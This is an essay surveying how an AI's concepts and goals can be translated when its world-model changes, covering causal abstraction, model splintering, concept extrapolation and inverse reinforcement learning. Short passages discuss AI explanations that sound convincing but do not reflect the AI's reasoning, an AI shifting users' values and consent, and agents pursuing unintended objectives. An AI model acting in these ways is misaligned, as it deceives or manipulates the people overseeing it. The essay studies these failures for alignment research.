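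The check confirms that the model responds to the passage, but a reader still has to work out what in the passage it is responding to. Stories about a diamond in a vault might activate a direction for diamonds, for theft, or for what a camera shows. The programmers who wanted to define diamond with labelled pictures had the same problem. Lindsey's team builds monitors for models in use on tools that turn activations into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

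### Concepts without a word

The methods so far translate an AI's concepts into existing human language. This can go wrong because people have no word for the concept, because no explanation is short enough for them to follow, or because they understand the explanation but have no view about whether the thing is good or bad.

The best-known study of AI concepts with no human counterpart is about chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for concepts that human players lack. They released the study in 2023, and a journal published it in 2025.

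They represented each concept as a direction v in the space of the network's activations. For a given position, AlphaZero compares the line of play it prefers with weaker alternatives. The researchers looked for a v with as few non-zero entries as possible that scored the preferred line higher at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the activation at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ the activation at the same step of a weaker one.

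Many such directions would be useless to a person, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed the concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was novel, they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from games between strong human players. They kept a direction if the patterns in AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the patterns in human games could.

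Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that expressed the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and attempted new positions. All four improved, by between about 6 and 42 percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from practice with this type of puzzle, and with so few players and positions, the smallest improvement could easily be chance. Still, the results suggest that experts can learn something from concepts that passed both filters. The players learned from examples, without names or definitions for the concepts.

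The filters also limit what the study can show about AI concepts in general. They removed any concept that a weaker copy of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw those concepts. The players also did not have to decide whether they valued what they were learning, because chess players already want to win.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people and AI systems should share new words for concepts that only one side has. In their method, researchers add a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it, using examples of the responses the word should produce. Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controlled the length of the model's answers and another that made the answers more varied.

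Both words stood for things that people could already describe, so the experiments showed that people can teach a machine a new word. Learning a machine's concept is harder. Someone who used a new word successfully in instructions might know what it made the model do without knowing when the concept applied. Still, a new word could be a useful start, because people learn many ordinary words from examples, as the grandmasters learned chess patterns. How many new words people would need depends partly on whether neural networks and people tend to form similar representations.

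### Concepts without a short explanation

Naming an AI's concept does not help much if the concept takes a thousand pages to explain. Christiano and colleagues suspected in 2021 that at least some of the thinking in language models had no short explanation. More encouragingly, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that individual neurons in a language model's hidden layers are "concisely describable". But a concept may depend on thousands of neurons, and short descriptions of each neuron would not add up to a short description of the concept.

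In one case from mathematics, people were able to work through a puzzling result from an AI. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, points close to each other never land on the same output. The conjecture was that no two points anywhere then share an output, so the map has a polynomial inverse.

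Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 20 July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and they report that the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. The counterexample is a map that takes three numbers to three numbers. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0).

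A short calculation confirms this but doesn't explain why such a map should exist. The mathematician Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), published a day after the announcement, gives a formula for the number of equations that must hold for the determinant to be constant. There are 1,329 of them, but a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the map looks like an enormous coincidence.

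Tao rebuilt the example from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to give a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, L₁L₂L₃. Any one of them can serve as L while the other two form Q, so three different pairs give the same cubic, which is why three inputs share an output. Tao then required L and Q to have no root in common and fixed their relative scale. After a small change to the cubic, one can still tell which root belonged to L, so nearby pairs never give the same result.

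The pairs that satisfy this requirement form a four-dimensional space. The conjecture concerns ordinary space of matching dimensions, so Tao took a three-dimensional slice. With the right choice, the slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and this gives the counterexample. Tao confirmed that equivalence by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took another approach and explained which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

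Most of the apparent coincidence therefore had a short explanation in terms that mathematicians already used. Finding it took Tao's expertise and some help from a chatbot, which he used to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. *Brute intelligence* quotes Tao asking the chatbot whether a general theory lay behind a symmetry in the formula. ARC had doubted that this kind of assisted science could keep pace with what a network learns in training. It did so easily here, but Tao had to explain only a formula of a few lines, whereas ARC was concerned with an entire model of the world. Tao also explained only the formula itself, and the AI may have found it in a quite different way.

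### Concepts without an attitude

Even a complete and simple explanation may leave people unsure what they want. For example, carbon-14 has a name and can be explained in one sentence, but that doesn't settle whether a diamond maximizer should count diamond made from it. By contrast, the players had no names for AlphaZero's concepts but already knew what the concepts were for.

According to one hopeful argument, this seldom matters, because events that people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people can understand. For example, an AI might build tiny machines that slightly bias events in human brains, so that people gradually choose to make more paperclips. People could object without understanding the machines if the AI told them that seemingly random events were all pushing human choices towards paperclips.

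The argument works when people can recognise the consequence and already have a view about it. Manipulation of their choices is an easy case. A harder case would be the kind of AI Christiano and colleagues describe, which forecasts society using principles that don't refer to individuals' beliefs or preferences. Suppose one of its variables measures some large-scale pattern in how ideas spread. People might learn a word for the pattern and understand the explanation, but still not know whether they wanted more of it.

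People could judge an unfamiliar pattern by its effects on health, freedom and other things they already value. If two plans had the same effects on these things and differed only in the pattern, this approach would rate them equally. But people sometimes come to value a thing for itself after they learn to see it, as many now value biodiversity. Training a reporter on people's present answers would not reveal such a preference, because they have not formed it yet.

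## Relating values across levels of description by causal abstraction

De Blanc compared two models through the observations and actions they shared. Research on causal abstraction compares models variable by variable, by checking whether a change to one has the same effects as a matching change to the other. The models describe the same system at different levels of detail. For example, one might describe a gas by its molecules and the other by its temperature.

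### Matching the effects of interventions

A *structural causal model* has a set of variables and an equation that gives each variable's value in terms of other variables and outside influences. An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value. For example, a thermostat normally controls a heater, which controls the temperature. If someone forces the heater on, the heater no longer depends on the thermostat, but it still warms the room.

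Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, defined when a coarse model is consistent with a detailed one. Their definition uses two maps. The map τ turns each detailed state into a coarse one, such as a list of molecular velocities into a temperature. The map ω does the same for interventions, so it might turn "give the molecules these velocities" into "set the temperature to 20 degrees". For every allowed detailed intervention i, the maps must satisfy

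τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model

Intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening. If the models involve chance, both results are probability distributions.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this definition can count one model as an abstraction of another even when the two have little to do with each other. One of their examples amounts to a switch and a lamp. In one model the switch controls the lamp, and in the other the two are unconnected. Suppose the only intervention allowed in the connected model is to set the switch, and the only one allowed in the unconnected model is to set the switch and the lamp both on or both off. If ω pairs these interventions, the results always match, so each model counts as an abstraction of the other.

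Beckers and Halpern prevented this by deriving ω from τ. A detailed intervention counts as "set the temperature to 20" only if the detailed states it leaves possible translate into exactly the coarse states with that temperature. They also required every coarse state to correspond to some detailed state. Their strictest definition, *constructive abstraction*, requires dividing the detailed variables into separate groups and computing each coarse variable from one group. The grouping matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, agreement under interventions does not show where the detailed model represents each coarse variable.

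### Carrying a utility function down

When an agent replaces a coarse model with a detailed one, τ can serve as the translation map. The agent composes its old utility function with τ, as de Blanc did with φ:

U′(s) = U(τ(s))

This gives every detailed state a utility even if τ is badly chosen. The causal condition ensures that each action covered by ω also has the same expected utility in both models. The agent can therefore keep planning in terms of temperature and make the same choices it would have made by tracking every molecule.

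This condition is stronger than agreement about an undisturbed system. Two models can make the same predictions about barometers and storms but different predictions about what happens when someone moves the barometer's needle. The condition is also weaker than de Blanc's in one way, because only the coarse effects have to match, and mapping the detailed model to the coarse one and back doesn't have to recover the detailed model. However, it doesn't help with the coin in the sealed box, because exchanging heads and tails also preserves the effects of every intervention.

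### Total cholesterol

Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate a failed abstraction with a case from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that changed it. Some trials found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total combines LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it.

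Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's risk score is

R = 10 + 2 × LDL − 3 × HDL

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any diet | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Diet that lowers LDL | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Diet that lowers HDL | 4 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

Both diets satisfy the instruction "lower total cholesterol to 5", but one reduces the risk and the other increases it. A model that contains only the total and the risk predicts a single risk score for a total of 5, so it must be wrong about at least one diet. If each unit of either kind of cholesterol added 2 to the risk, the total would be enough to predict it.

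Suppose that programmers gave a medical agent the utility function U = −(total cholesterol). Composing this with τ gives −(LDL + HDL), which is well defined on the detailed model but rates the two diets equally. That would be correct if the programmers valued low cholesterol for its own sake. But they almost certainly wanted healthy hearts and had assumed that lowering the total would always help, so the translated function does not serve their purpose.

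The agent can infer from the failure that its old variable combines things with different effects, and it can compare the two diets to see where the abstraction fails. It could then score the risk directly, or ask the programmers whether the risk was what they cared about, since it cannot determine this from the causal models alone. Even a successful abstraction leaves some questions of value open, such as which carbon isotopes a diamond maximizer should count.

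### Approximate abstractions

Few coarse models match a detailed model exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) discuss a model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. The model summarises detailed maps of wind and sea temperature in two variables, and its predictions are only roughly right. Beckers and colleagues measure the error of such a model as the largest distance that any intervention produces between the two sides of the causal condition. In the cholesterol example, the best single prediction for a total of 5 is a risk of 12.5, which is off by 2.5 for each diet.

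Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance open because people care about different variables. This is useful for translating goals because an agent can measure the distance between coarse states with its old utility function. If the coarse model never gets an action's expected utility wrong by more than α, an agent that plans with it loses at most 2α of expected utility. An agent that wants to minimise risk but cannot tell the two diets apart might choose the one that lowers HDL and so lose 5 points, twice the error.

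Considering only the worst case can be too pessimistic. Someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan almost never does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore let each way of carrying out a coarse intervention have its own probability. If the usual diet lowers LDL 90% of the time and HDL 10% of the time, the intervention "lower the total to 5" has an average risk of 10.5.

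That average holds only while people keep using the same diet. An agent that searches for easier ways to lower the total may find one that mostly lowers HDL, and pursuing the old goal will then cause harm. Changes in background conditions can cause similar problems. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) notes that an abstraction learned under one set of conditions may not hold under others, and that learning one that holds in every environment is computationally infeasible.

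### Swapping states inside a neural network

*Causal Abstraction* (Atticus Geiger and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) proposes this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers. The network is the detailed model, and the coarse model is an algorithm that a researcher thinks the network may be using.

In one standard task, a network receives two pairs of objects and has to output "true" exactly when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm uses one variable for whether the objects in the first pair match and another for the second pair, then compares the two.

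To test this, a researcher runs the network on two inputs. In one, only the first pair matches, so the correct answer is "no". In the other, both pairs match. The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the activations thought to represent the second pair with those from the other run. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "yes". This swap is called an *interchange intervention*, and the share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

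Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They swap some of the new numbers and convert the list back. Distributed alignment search trains the map to make the swaps succeed. Researchers usually limit the map to rotations or other linear functions.

### When the map does the work

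Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed this limit in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The set of possible inputs must be countable, the network must have enough room for the algorithm's variables, and each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to produce every possible answer. Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and choose activations that produce that answer.

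Their experiments included networks that could do the task and some that could not. They trained a small three-layer network on the four-object task until its answers were almost always right. With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the relevant variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

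They then tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Only the larger models learned to do this. With non-linear maps, the swaps matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time even in untrained models. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the largest model had finished training.

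One algorithm for the task with four objects stayed at only about 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the non-linear maps were too small. In the language models, a map trained on some names also did badly on sentences with different names.

The danger for an agent translating its values is that a concept it finds may come from the map rather than from the model being interpreted. A householder who looked for "comfort" inside a heating controller's network could get an excellent score even if the network didn't represent comfort, because the map had learned to compute it. A good match is therefore informative only if the map is restricted, and the result depends heavily on the choice of restriction. Hilary Putnam had raised a similar problem in philosophy, arguing that it is easy to find interpretations that make a set of sentences true.

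### Proposed limits

The simplest limit is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, but they have no general rule for balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) may justify the limit. It proves that, in networks with either of two common activation functions, minimal solutions to the same hard tasks are related by linear maps. But a person and an AI may not have learned the same tasks, and their solutions may not be minimal. Allowing only linear maps can also miss real variables, since some small networks trained to repeat sequences store the symbols non-linearly.

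Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that even a very complicated map gives real control over the network in principle, so they accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. A child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces because they have a general idea of sameness should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. By this standard, the map that failed on new names explains little. Testing a map on new cases suits value translation well, because an agent needs its goal to apply to situations that nobody used to fit the map, but people can run the test only on cases where they already know the right answer.

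Even linear maps can make a model appear to follow a rule that it doesn't. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model for an absurd grammatical rule that it does not follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found a variable that appeared to implement the rule. The model's activations had one direction that distinguished the subject's gender and another that controlled the verb. The map combined them, so swapping in a different gender also changed the verb.

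The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column, and researchers had suggested that a language model might do so too. The map identified a variable that changed the tens digit as expected. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions the map had used, the model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model therefore seems to rely little on this variable, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

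A goal attached to such a variable could pass every swap test while depending on a connection the model does not use. Deleting the variable is another useful check, but only when the model already performs a task that should depend on that variable. Sutter and colleagues could not use this check on the grammatical rule because the model had never followed that rule.

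## Concepts that come apart: model splintering and concept extrapolation

To the medical agent, "lower total cholesterol" and "protect the heart" seemed to be the same goal until it learned that there were two kinds of cholesterol. Armstrong's 2020 essay on model splintering is about changes like this, in which a better model separates several things that one concept had grouped together.

The same thing can happen to people without any new science. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. Those loyalties were compatible while Yugoslavia lasted, but its collapse in the early 1990s forced such people to choose between them.

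### Models and refinements

Armstrong wanted a definition of "model" that would cover gas laws, causal networks and AIXI's programs alike. His has three parts:

M = {F, E, Q}

F is the set of features the model uses, such as pressure and temperature. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to work. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, E excludes environments in which objects move at nearly the speed of light. Q gives the probability of some facts about the environment given others, such as the pressure of a gas given its temperature and volume.

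A new model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} is a refinement of M if it covers every environment in E and predicts at least as well as M in those environments. A map q takes new environments to old ones. Several new environments can map to the same old one, because the new model draws finer distinctions, and some may have no old counterpart.

Armstrong illustrates this with gases. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of any gas, where R is a constant. The van der Waals equation adds two corrections that vary by gas, one for the volume of the molecules and one for the attraction between them. At ordinary pressures these corrections are tiny, so q maps helium and carbon dioxide under the same conditions to a single environment in the old model, discarding the type of gas. But for one mole in a litre at 300 kelvin, the ideal law predicts 24.9 bar for any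 gas, while the van der Waals equation predicts about 25.5 bar for helium and 22.4 for carbon dioxide. The old model does not work well here, so q does not cover these environments.

Armstrong writes the goal as a reward function R, which gives each environment a number. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R* on the new model that agrees with R wherever q applies:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

This resembles the way de Blanc composed U with φ. But where q does not apply, the equation does not constrain R*. Suppose engineers wanted to keep a tank below 24 bar and wrote the alarm rule in terms of nRT/V, which equals pressure under the ideal gas law. For the squeezed carbon dioxide, nRT/V is 24.9 bar but the pressure is 22.4 bar, so the alarm sounds if the extended rule uses nRT/V but not if it uses pressure.

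### Red cubes and blue eggs

In Armstrong's main example, which he borrowed from Yudkowsky, a factory handles red cubes and blue eggs. The cubes are smooth and dark, while the eggs are furred and glow in the dark. The old reward counts red objects, and the refined model also includes shape and glow. Because every cube in training has all four of the features red, smooth, cube and dark, and every egg has none of them, any rule of this form gives the same count:

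α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, where α + β + γ + δ = 1

Counting red things fits, and so does counting cubes. So does "cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red", even though it penalises redness. The three rules come apart only when an unusual object turns up:

| Object | Count red things | Count cubes | Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, smooth, dark cube (ordinary) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
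| Blue, furred, glowing egg (ordinary) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that followed the last rule and had a pot of paint would paint every red cube blue, because that would double its score. Yet ordinary objects would not reveal this flaw. Even an agent that could see only colours would score a red object correctly, because it would infer that the object was a smooth, dark cube.

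A refinement *splinters* a reward when the reward has several natural refactorings that disagree. Finer distinctions alone do not cause this. For example, if the agent learns to tell red from reddish-purple, but every reddish-purple object is still a smooth, dark cube, the refactorings still agree.

### What makes a refactoring natural

Without the word "natural", almost any change would count as splintering. Armstrong imagines that the factory receives one extra, ordinary cube. "Count red objects" and "count red objects except that one" agree on everything in training but disagree about the new cube. To exclude the second rule, he requires a natural refactoring to be simple to define from the new model's features. He admits this is loose and suggests treating naturalness and splintering as matters of degree.

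Simplicity also depends on which features the model has. Armstrong notes that it makes a big difference whether a model records the temperature or the departure from a standard temperature. Two agents that make identical predictions could therefore disagree about which extensions are natural.

The simple extension may also be wrong. A commenter described a factory manager who keeps one cube and one egg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two objects alone, even though that exception makes its sorting rule less natural.

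Daniel Filan pressed Armstrong on this in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps getting longer, so the world is always entering a state that no earlier data covers. Someone who wants a high bank balance presumably still wants one after the next block is added, but a rule that reverses the preference at that point fits all the earlier data equally well.

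Armstrong agreed that splintering in this sense happens constantly. He would rule out the reversal by appealing to simplicity, to the absence of such reversals elsewhere in human values, and to people's own view that their values should not flip for no reason. He compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, which asks what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. The comparison is fair, except that an agent that has extended a value wrongly may never observe anything that reveals the mistake, whereas observations eventually contradict a bad prediction.

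### Why small steps can mislead

A series of natural refactorings is not necessarily natural as a whole. Suppose an agent is trained on red cubes and blue eggs, with a model that includes only colour and a reward for red objects. It then moves to a wider world where cubes and eggs come in both colours. Because its model includes only colour, the one natural extension of the reward is to keep counting red objects. Later the agent adds shape to its model. There is again one natural extension, because the agent is already counting red objects in a world where colour and shape are unrelated.

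Neither step splinters the reward. But if the agent went directly from its training data to the final model, it would find two natural rules, counting red objects and counting cubes, and nothing in the data would favour either. By taking two steps, the agent settles on one rule without anyone considering the choice. Armstrong therefore wants the agent to check each new model against its model of the training environment rather than against the last version of its reward.

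This complicates his case for studying the step from one imperfect model to the next. Many approaches start from an ideal, such as AIXI's set of all programs, and try to approximate it. Armstrong objects that nobody has a moral ideal that programmers could implement, or an algorithm for finding one. People begin with partial rules and extend them as new cases arise, and they can often recognise an improvement without knowing what would be perfect. Constructing an ideal that covered every possible universe would also be harder than necessary. If nobody ever creates a race of willing slaves, for example, an AI need not know how to treat one.

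Armstrong adds that an idealised agent design can hide the moment when a concept breaks. When AIXI's evidence begins to favour quantum physics, AIXI shifts probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation. Nothing in the algorithm marks this shift as a good time to ask for help. This is a strong argument for examining transitions, but the factory example shows that each transition can look sensible while the whole sequence amounts to a choice that nobody approved.

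The framework may be too general to guide that examination. Armstrong told AXRP that it can express any change of ontology, including very strange ones, but that he did not know whether it was useful except as a tool for thinking. One can easily construct examples in it where extending a concept succeeds and others where it fails. He expected experiments to show which kind of example human values resemble.

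### Extending a concept

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features. When the features separate, as the signs of death did once surgeons could transplant hearts, concept extrapolation extends the concept while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. An agent would generate several extensions that fit its training, look for situations where they conflict, and ask a person or act cautiously.

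The number of possible extensions is enormous, so the agent needs a way to find the relevant ones. In an example Armstrong gave on AXRP, each training image shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is also a feature that would be enough to label the images. If the agent then sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. If the images instead combined the left half of a zero with the right half of a one, it would notice different features. The unlabelled data therefore indicates which distinctions matter in the agent's new environment.

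This can work for features nobody noticed during training. The factory's cubes contain palladium and its eggs contain vanadium. If the agent later discovers this and finds that many cubes elsewhere contain vanadium, it can look back at its training data and see that its reward could always have meant "count things containing palladium".

Asking a person how a concept applies to a new case helps only if their own concept covers that case. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but did not express in enough detail from preferences that are undefined in the new case. More feedback can settle the first kind, but someone has to make a decision about the second. Which problem arises depends partly on what the world contains. Armstrong suggested that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear, and that they would be much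 harder to apply if large numbers of Neanderthals had survived.

An agent that cannot ask for guidance might try to do reasonably well by every candidate reward. Armstrong suggested adding up the logarithms of the candidate rewards, so that each further gain in one reward counts for less. If an agent has ten units of effort to divide between two candidates and earns one point per unit from each, the plain sum is ten however it divides them, but the sum of logarithms is higher for five and five (3.2) than for nine and one (2.2). As Filan pointed out, the method fails when one candidate is the reverse of the other, because any gain for one is then a loss for the other. Armstrong called the method a placeholder. Other rules, including planning for the worst candidate, also have difficulties.

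He has also proposed penalising departures from the training environment by having the agent consider log Q(e), which is very low when an environment e would have been improbable in training. This discourages the agent from changing features that never varied in training. For example, an AI that learned to tell happy people from sad ones has no reason to object to replacing them all with cheerful robots, because everyone in its training data was human. But the penalty applies equally to harmless novelty, such as a date later than the end of training. Designers would have to list the features that are allowed to change, which means anticipating much of what the method was supposed to discover.

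### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong continued this work, released a test of the procedure, the HappyFaces benchmark, in 2022. In its labelled images, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". An algorithm trained on them could be learning to recognise either the expression or the text. It also receives unlabelled images, some mismatched, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". From these it has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the text.

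A person can then label a single mismatched image to show which classifier the trainers wanted. This is more efficient than labelling each doubtful image as it comes up, because that one label corrects the agent's goal for all of them.

The task is harder when there are fewer mismatched images. Aligned AI scored its entries by the average accuracy of both classifiers on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations. A score of 75% is no better than two classifiers that both read the text would get, since one would always be right and the other would be right half the time. Aligned AI's best result was 92.5%, when a tenth of the unlabelled images were mismatched, and its average was 90.3% across proportions from zero to 30%.

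The company compared its methods with one from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022). That method trains a model with several outputs, penalises them for sharing information on the unlabelled images, and then uses a few labels to choose between them. It works best when about half the images are mismatched, because the expression then gives no information about the text and the correct pair of classifiers incurs no penalty. When only a tenth are mismatched, the correct answers share about half a bit of information, so the method penalises the pair it should find.

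These are good results on an easy version of the problem. The designers chose two conspicuous features and told the algorithm to find two classifiers, whereas an agent in the world would not know how many ways its concepts might divide. One commenter thought the task was closer to clustering, since an algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and derive the two classifiers from them. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) later applied the procedure to an agent in a video game, again with two candidates.

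Armstrong told AXRP that asking a human was only a stopgap, and that a bigger challenge was to have the right extension among the candidates. He thinks that if an AI is unsure whether people want happy humans or videos of happy humans, most of the problem is solved. He strongly believes, but has not proved, that an AI with a good model of the world would find the "happy humans" candidate fairly easily, because happy humans explain the training data far more simply than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would.

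The person also has to be able to recognise the right candidate when it is on the list. Anyone can look at a smiling face marked "SAD" and say which feature they meant, but the perfect fake in ARC's vault would fool the person too.

### Holtman's objection

The researcher Koen Holtman doubted that Armstrong's examples all belonged together. He described a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, so that it learns to go by colour. A white cat falls outside its training conditions, and the classifier will probably mislabel it. But the classifier has not refined its model, since it still has the same pixels, labels and learned probabilities. Holtman suggested that splintering is something a learning system does to itself, unlike going out of distribution, which happens to it.

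The cat classifier's designers could prevent errors by collecting better pictures or having it detect unfamiliar ones. Designers of a system that rebuilds its own features could instead restrict which features it may change. Holtman favoured a reward based only on physical sensor readings and motor commands, but this has the same drawback as rewarding the heating controller for a thermometer reading.

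Armstrong replied that lessons from one situation might apply to the other, and that he was mainly interested in what an agent could do once it suspected trouble. Holtman agreed that the remedies might then be much the same. In Armstrong's framework, moving to a wider set of environments with the same features already counts as a refinement, and he said on AXRP that a repainted car and a change of ontology are opposite ends of a continuum.

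The reply reasonably defends the definitions, but Holtman's distinction limits what the experiments can show. A HappyFaces classifier receives the same kind of pixels before and after the mismatched images arrive, so its success is evidence about unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that, like the heating controller, has replaced the variables in which its goal was written.

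### When deployment changes the concept

In the cases so far, the agent discovers that a concept was already ambiguous. Some recent critics argue that using an AI can also make a concept ambiguous. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives the example of an AI trained to be transparent, where "transparent" means that it explains its reasoning clearly. It later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer, and the training does not settle whether clarity or faithfulness matters. Similarly, an AI that learned to get users' consent may gain so much trust that they approve things they would otherwise have refused.

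Both are good examples of splintering, and they show that an agent's own growing abilities can cause it. Spizzirri also argues, less convincingly, that retraining on new preferences will not help, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. People knew long before AI that a plausible explanation can be false, and courts have long set aside agreements obtained through undue influence. The old vocabulary already covered these distinctions, but the training failed to use it. An agent that noticed the ambiguity could ask, and most people would have an answer. Spizzirri cites experiments in which AI agents pursue objectives their developers did not intend, but these do not show that any value word had changed its meaning.

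Spizzirri argues that the trap is closure, the point at which a specification of values stops responding to the activity it governs. Regular retraining only replaces one fixed target with a newer one, so Spizzirri wants a system whose values, and the concepts behind them, develop through continuing interaction with people. Spizzirri acknowledges that it remains an open question whether anyone can build one. Such a system could also influence the people it learns from. If it has cultivated its users' trust, a concept of consent that keeps adapting to those users may come to include the manipulation it was supposed to exclude.

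Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls a broader form of this *performative target shift*. An AI's actions may change the preferences and values by which people later judge it. For example, widespread use of AI systems may gradually make people more willing to let them act independently. The same behaviour that once overstepped an AI's authority would then be what people wanted.

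This is a more serious difficulty for concept extrapolation than new vocabulary, because the procedure relies on people to choose between candidates, and the AI may have influenced their choice. But Großmann says only that the shift is possible and does not measure it. Values can also change and still be well defined, contrary to what his wider argument suggests. Designers could specify the values that people held at a particular date, although the AI would then ignore anything people had learned since. Großmann considers a proposal to replace fixed values with principles from a fair process, and replies that someone must still define a fair process. That is true, but people already distinguish, at least in clear cases, between persuading someone with evidence and wearing them down.

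A gradual shift of norms also resembles what happened to the agent that moved to a wider world and then added shape to its model. Each change may be small enough to seem natural, so comparing people's values with last year's would reveal no problem. Comparing their present answers with those they gave before deployment could show how far their values had shifted, but not whether they had learned something or been manipulated.

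## Carrying a learned reward into a changed environment or state representation

Armstrong's factory agent began with a reward that somebody wrote. Often nobody can write a reward, so the agent has to learn one by watching people. The learned reward may fail when the world starts to work differently, or when the agent describes the world with new states.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that earns as much reward as possible over time. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is below 1. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. A learned reward should be more useful than a copied policy, because an agent can use it to work out new behaviour when conditions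 change.

However, behaviour never picks out a single reward. A reward that is the same everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes no action better than another. There are also less trivial alternatives. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ by action a into

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is known as *potential shaping*. Over a long run, the Φ terms for each state the agent enters and then leaves cancel out, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions can't affect this term, so the best policy stays the same. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and colleagues with proving in 1999 that only this kind of change preserves the best policy under all possible *dynamics*, the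 rules for how actions lead from one state to the next.

### The rewired heater

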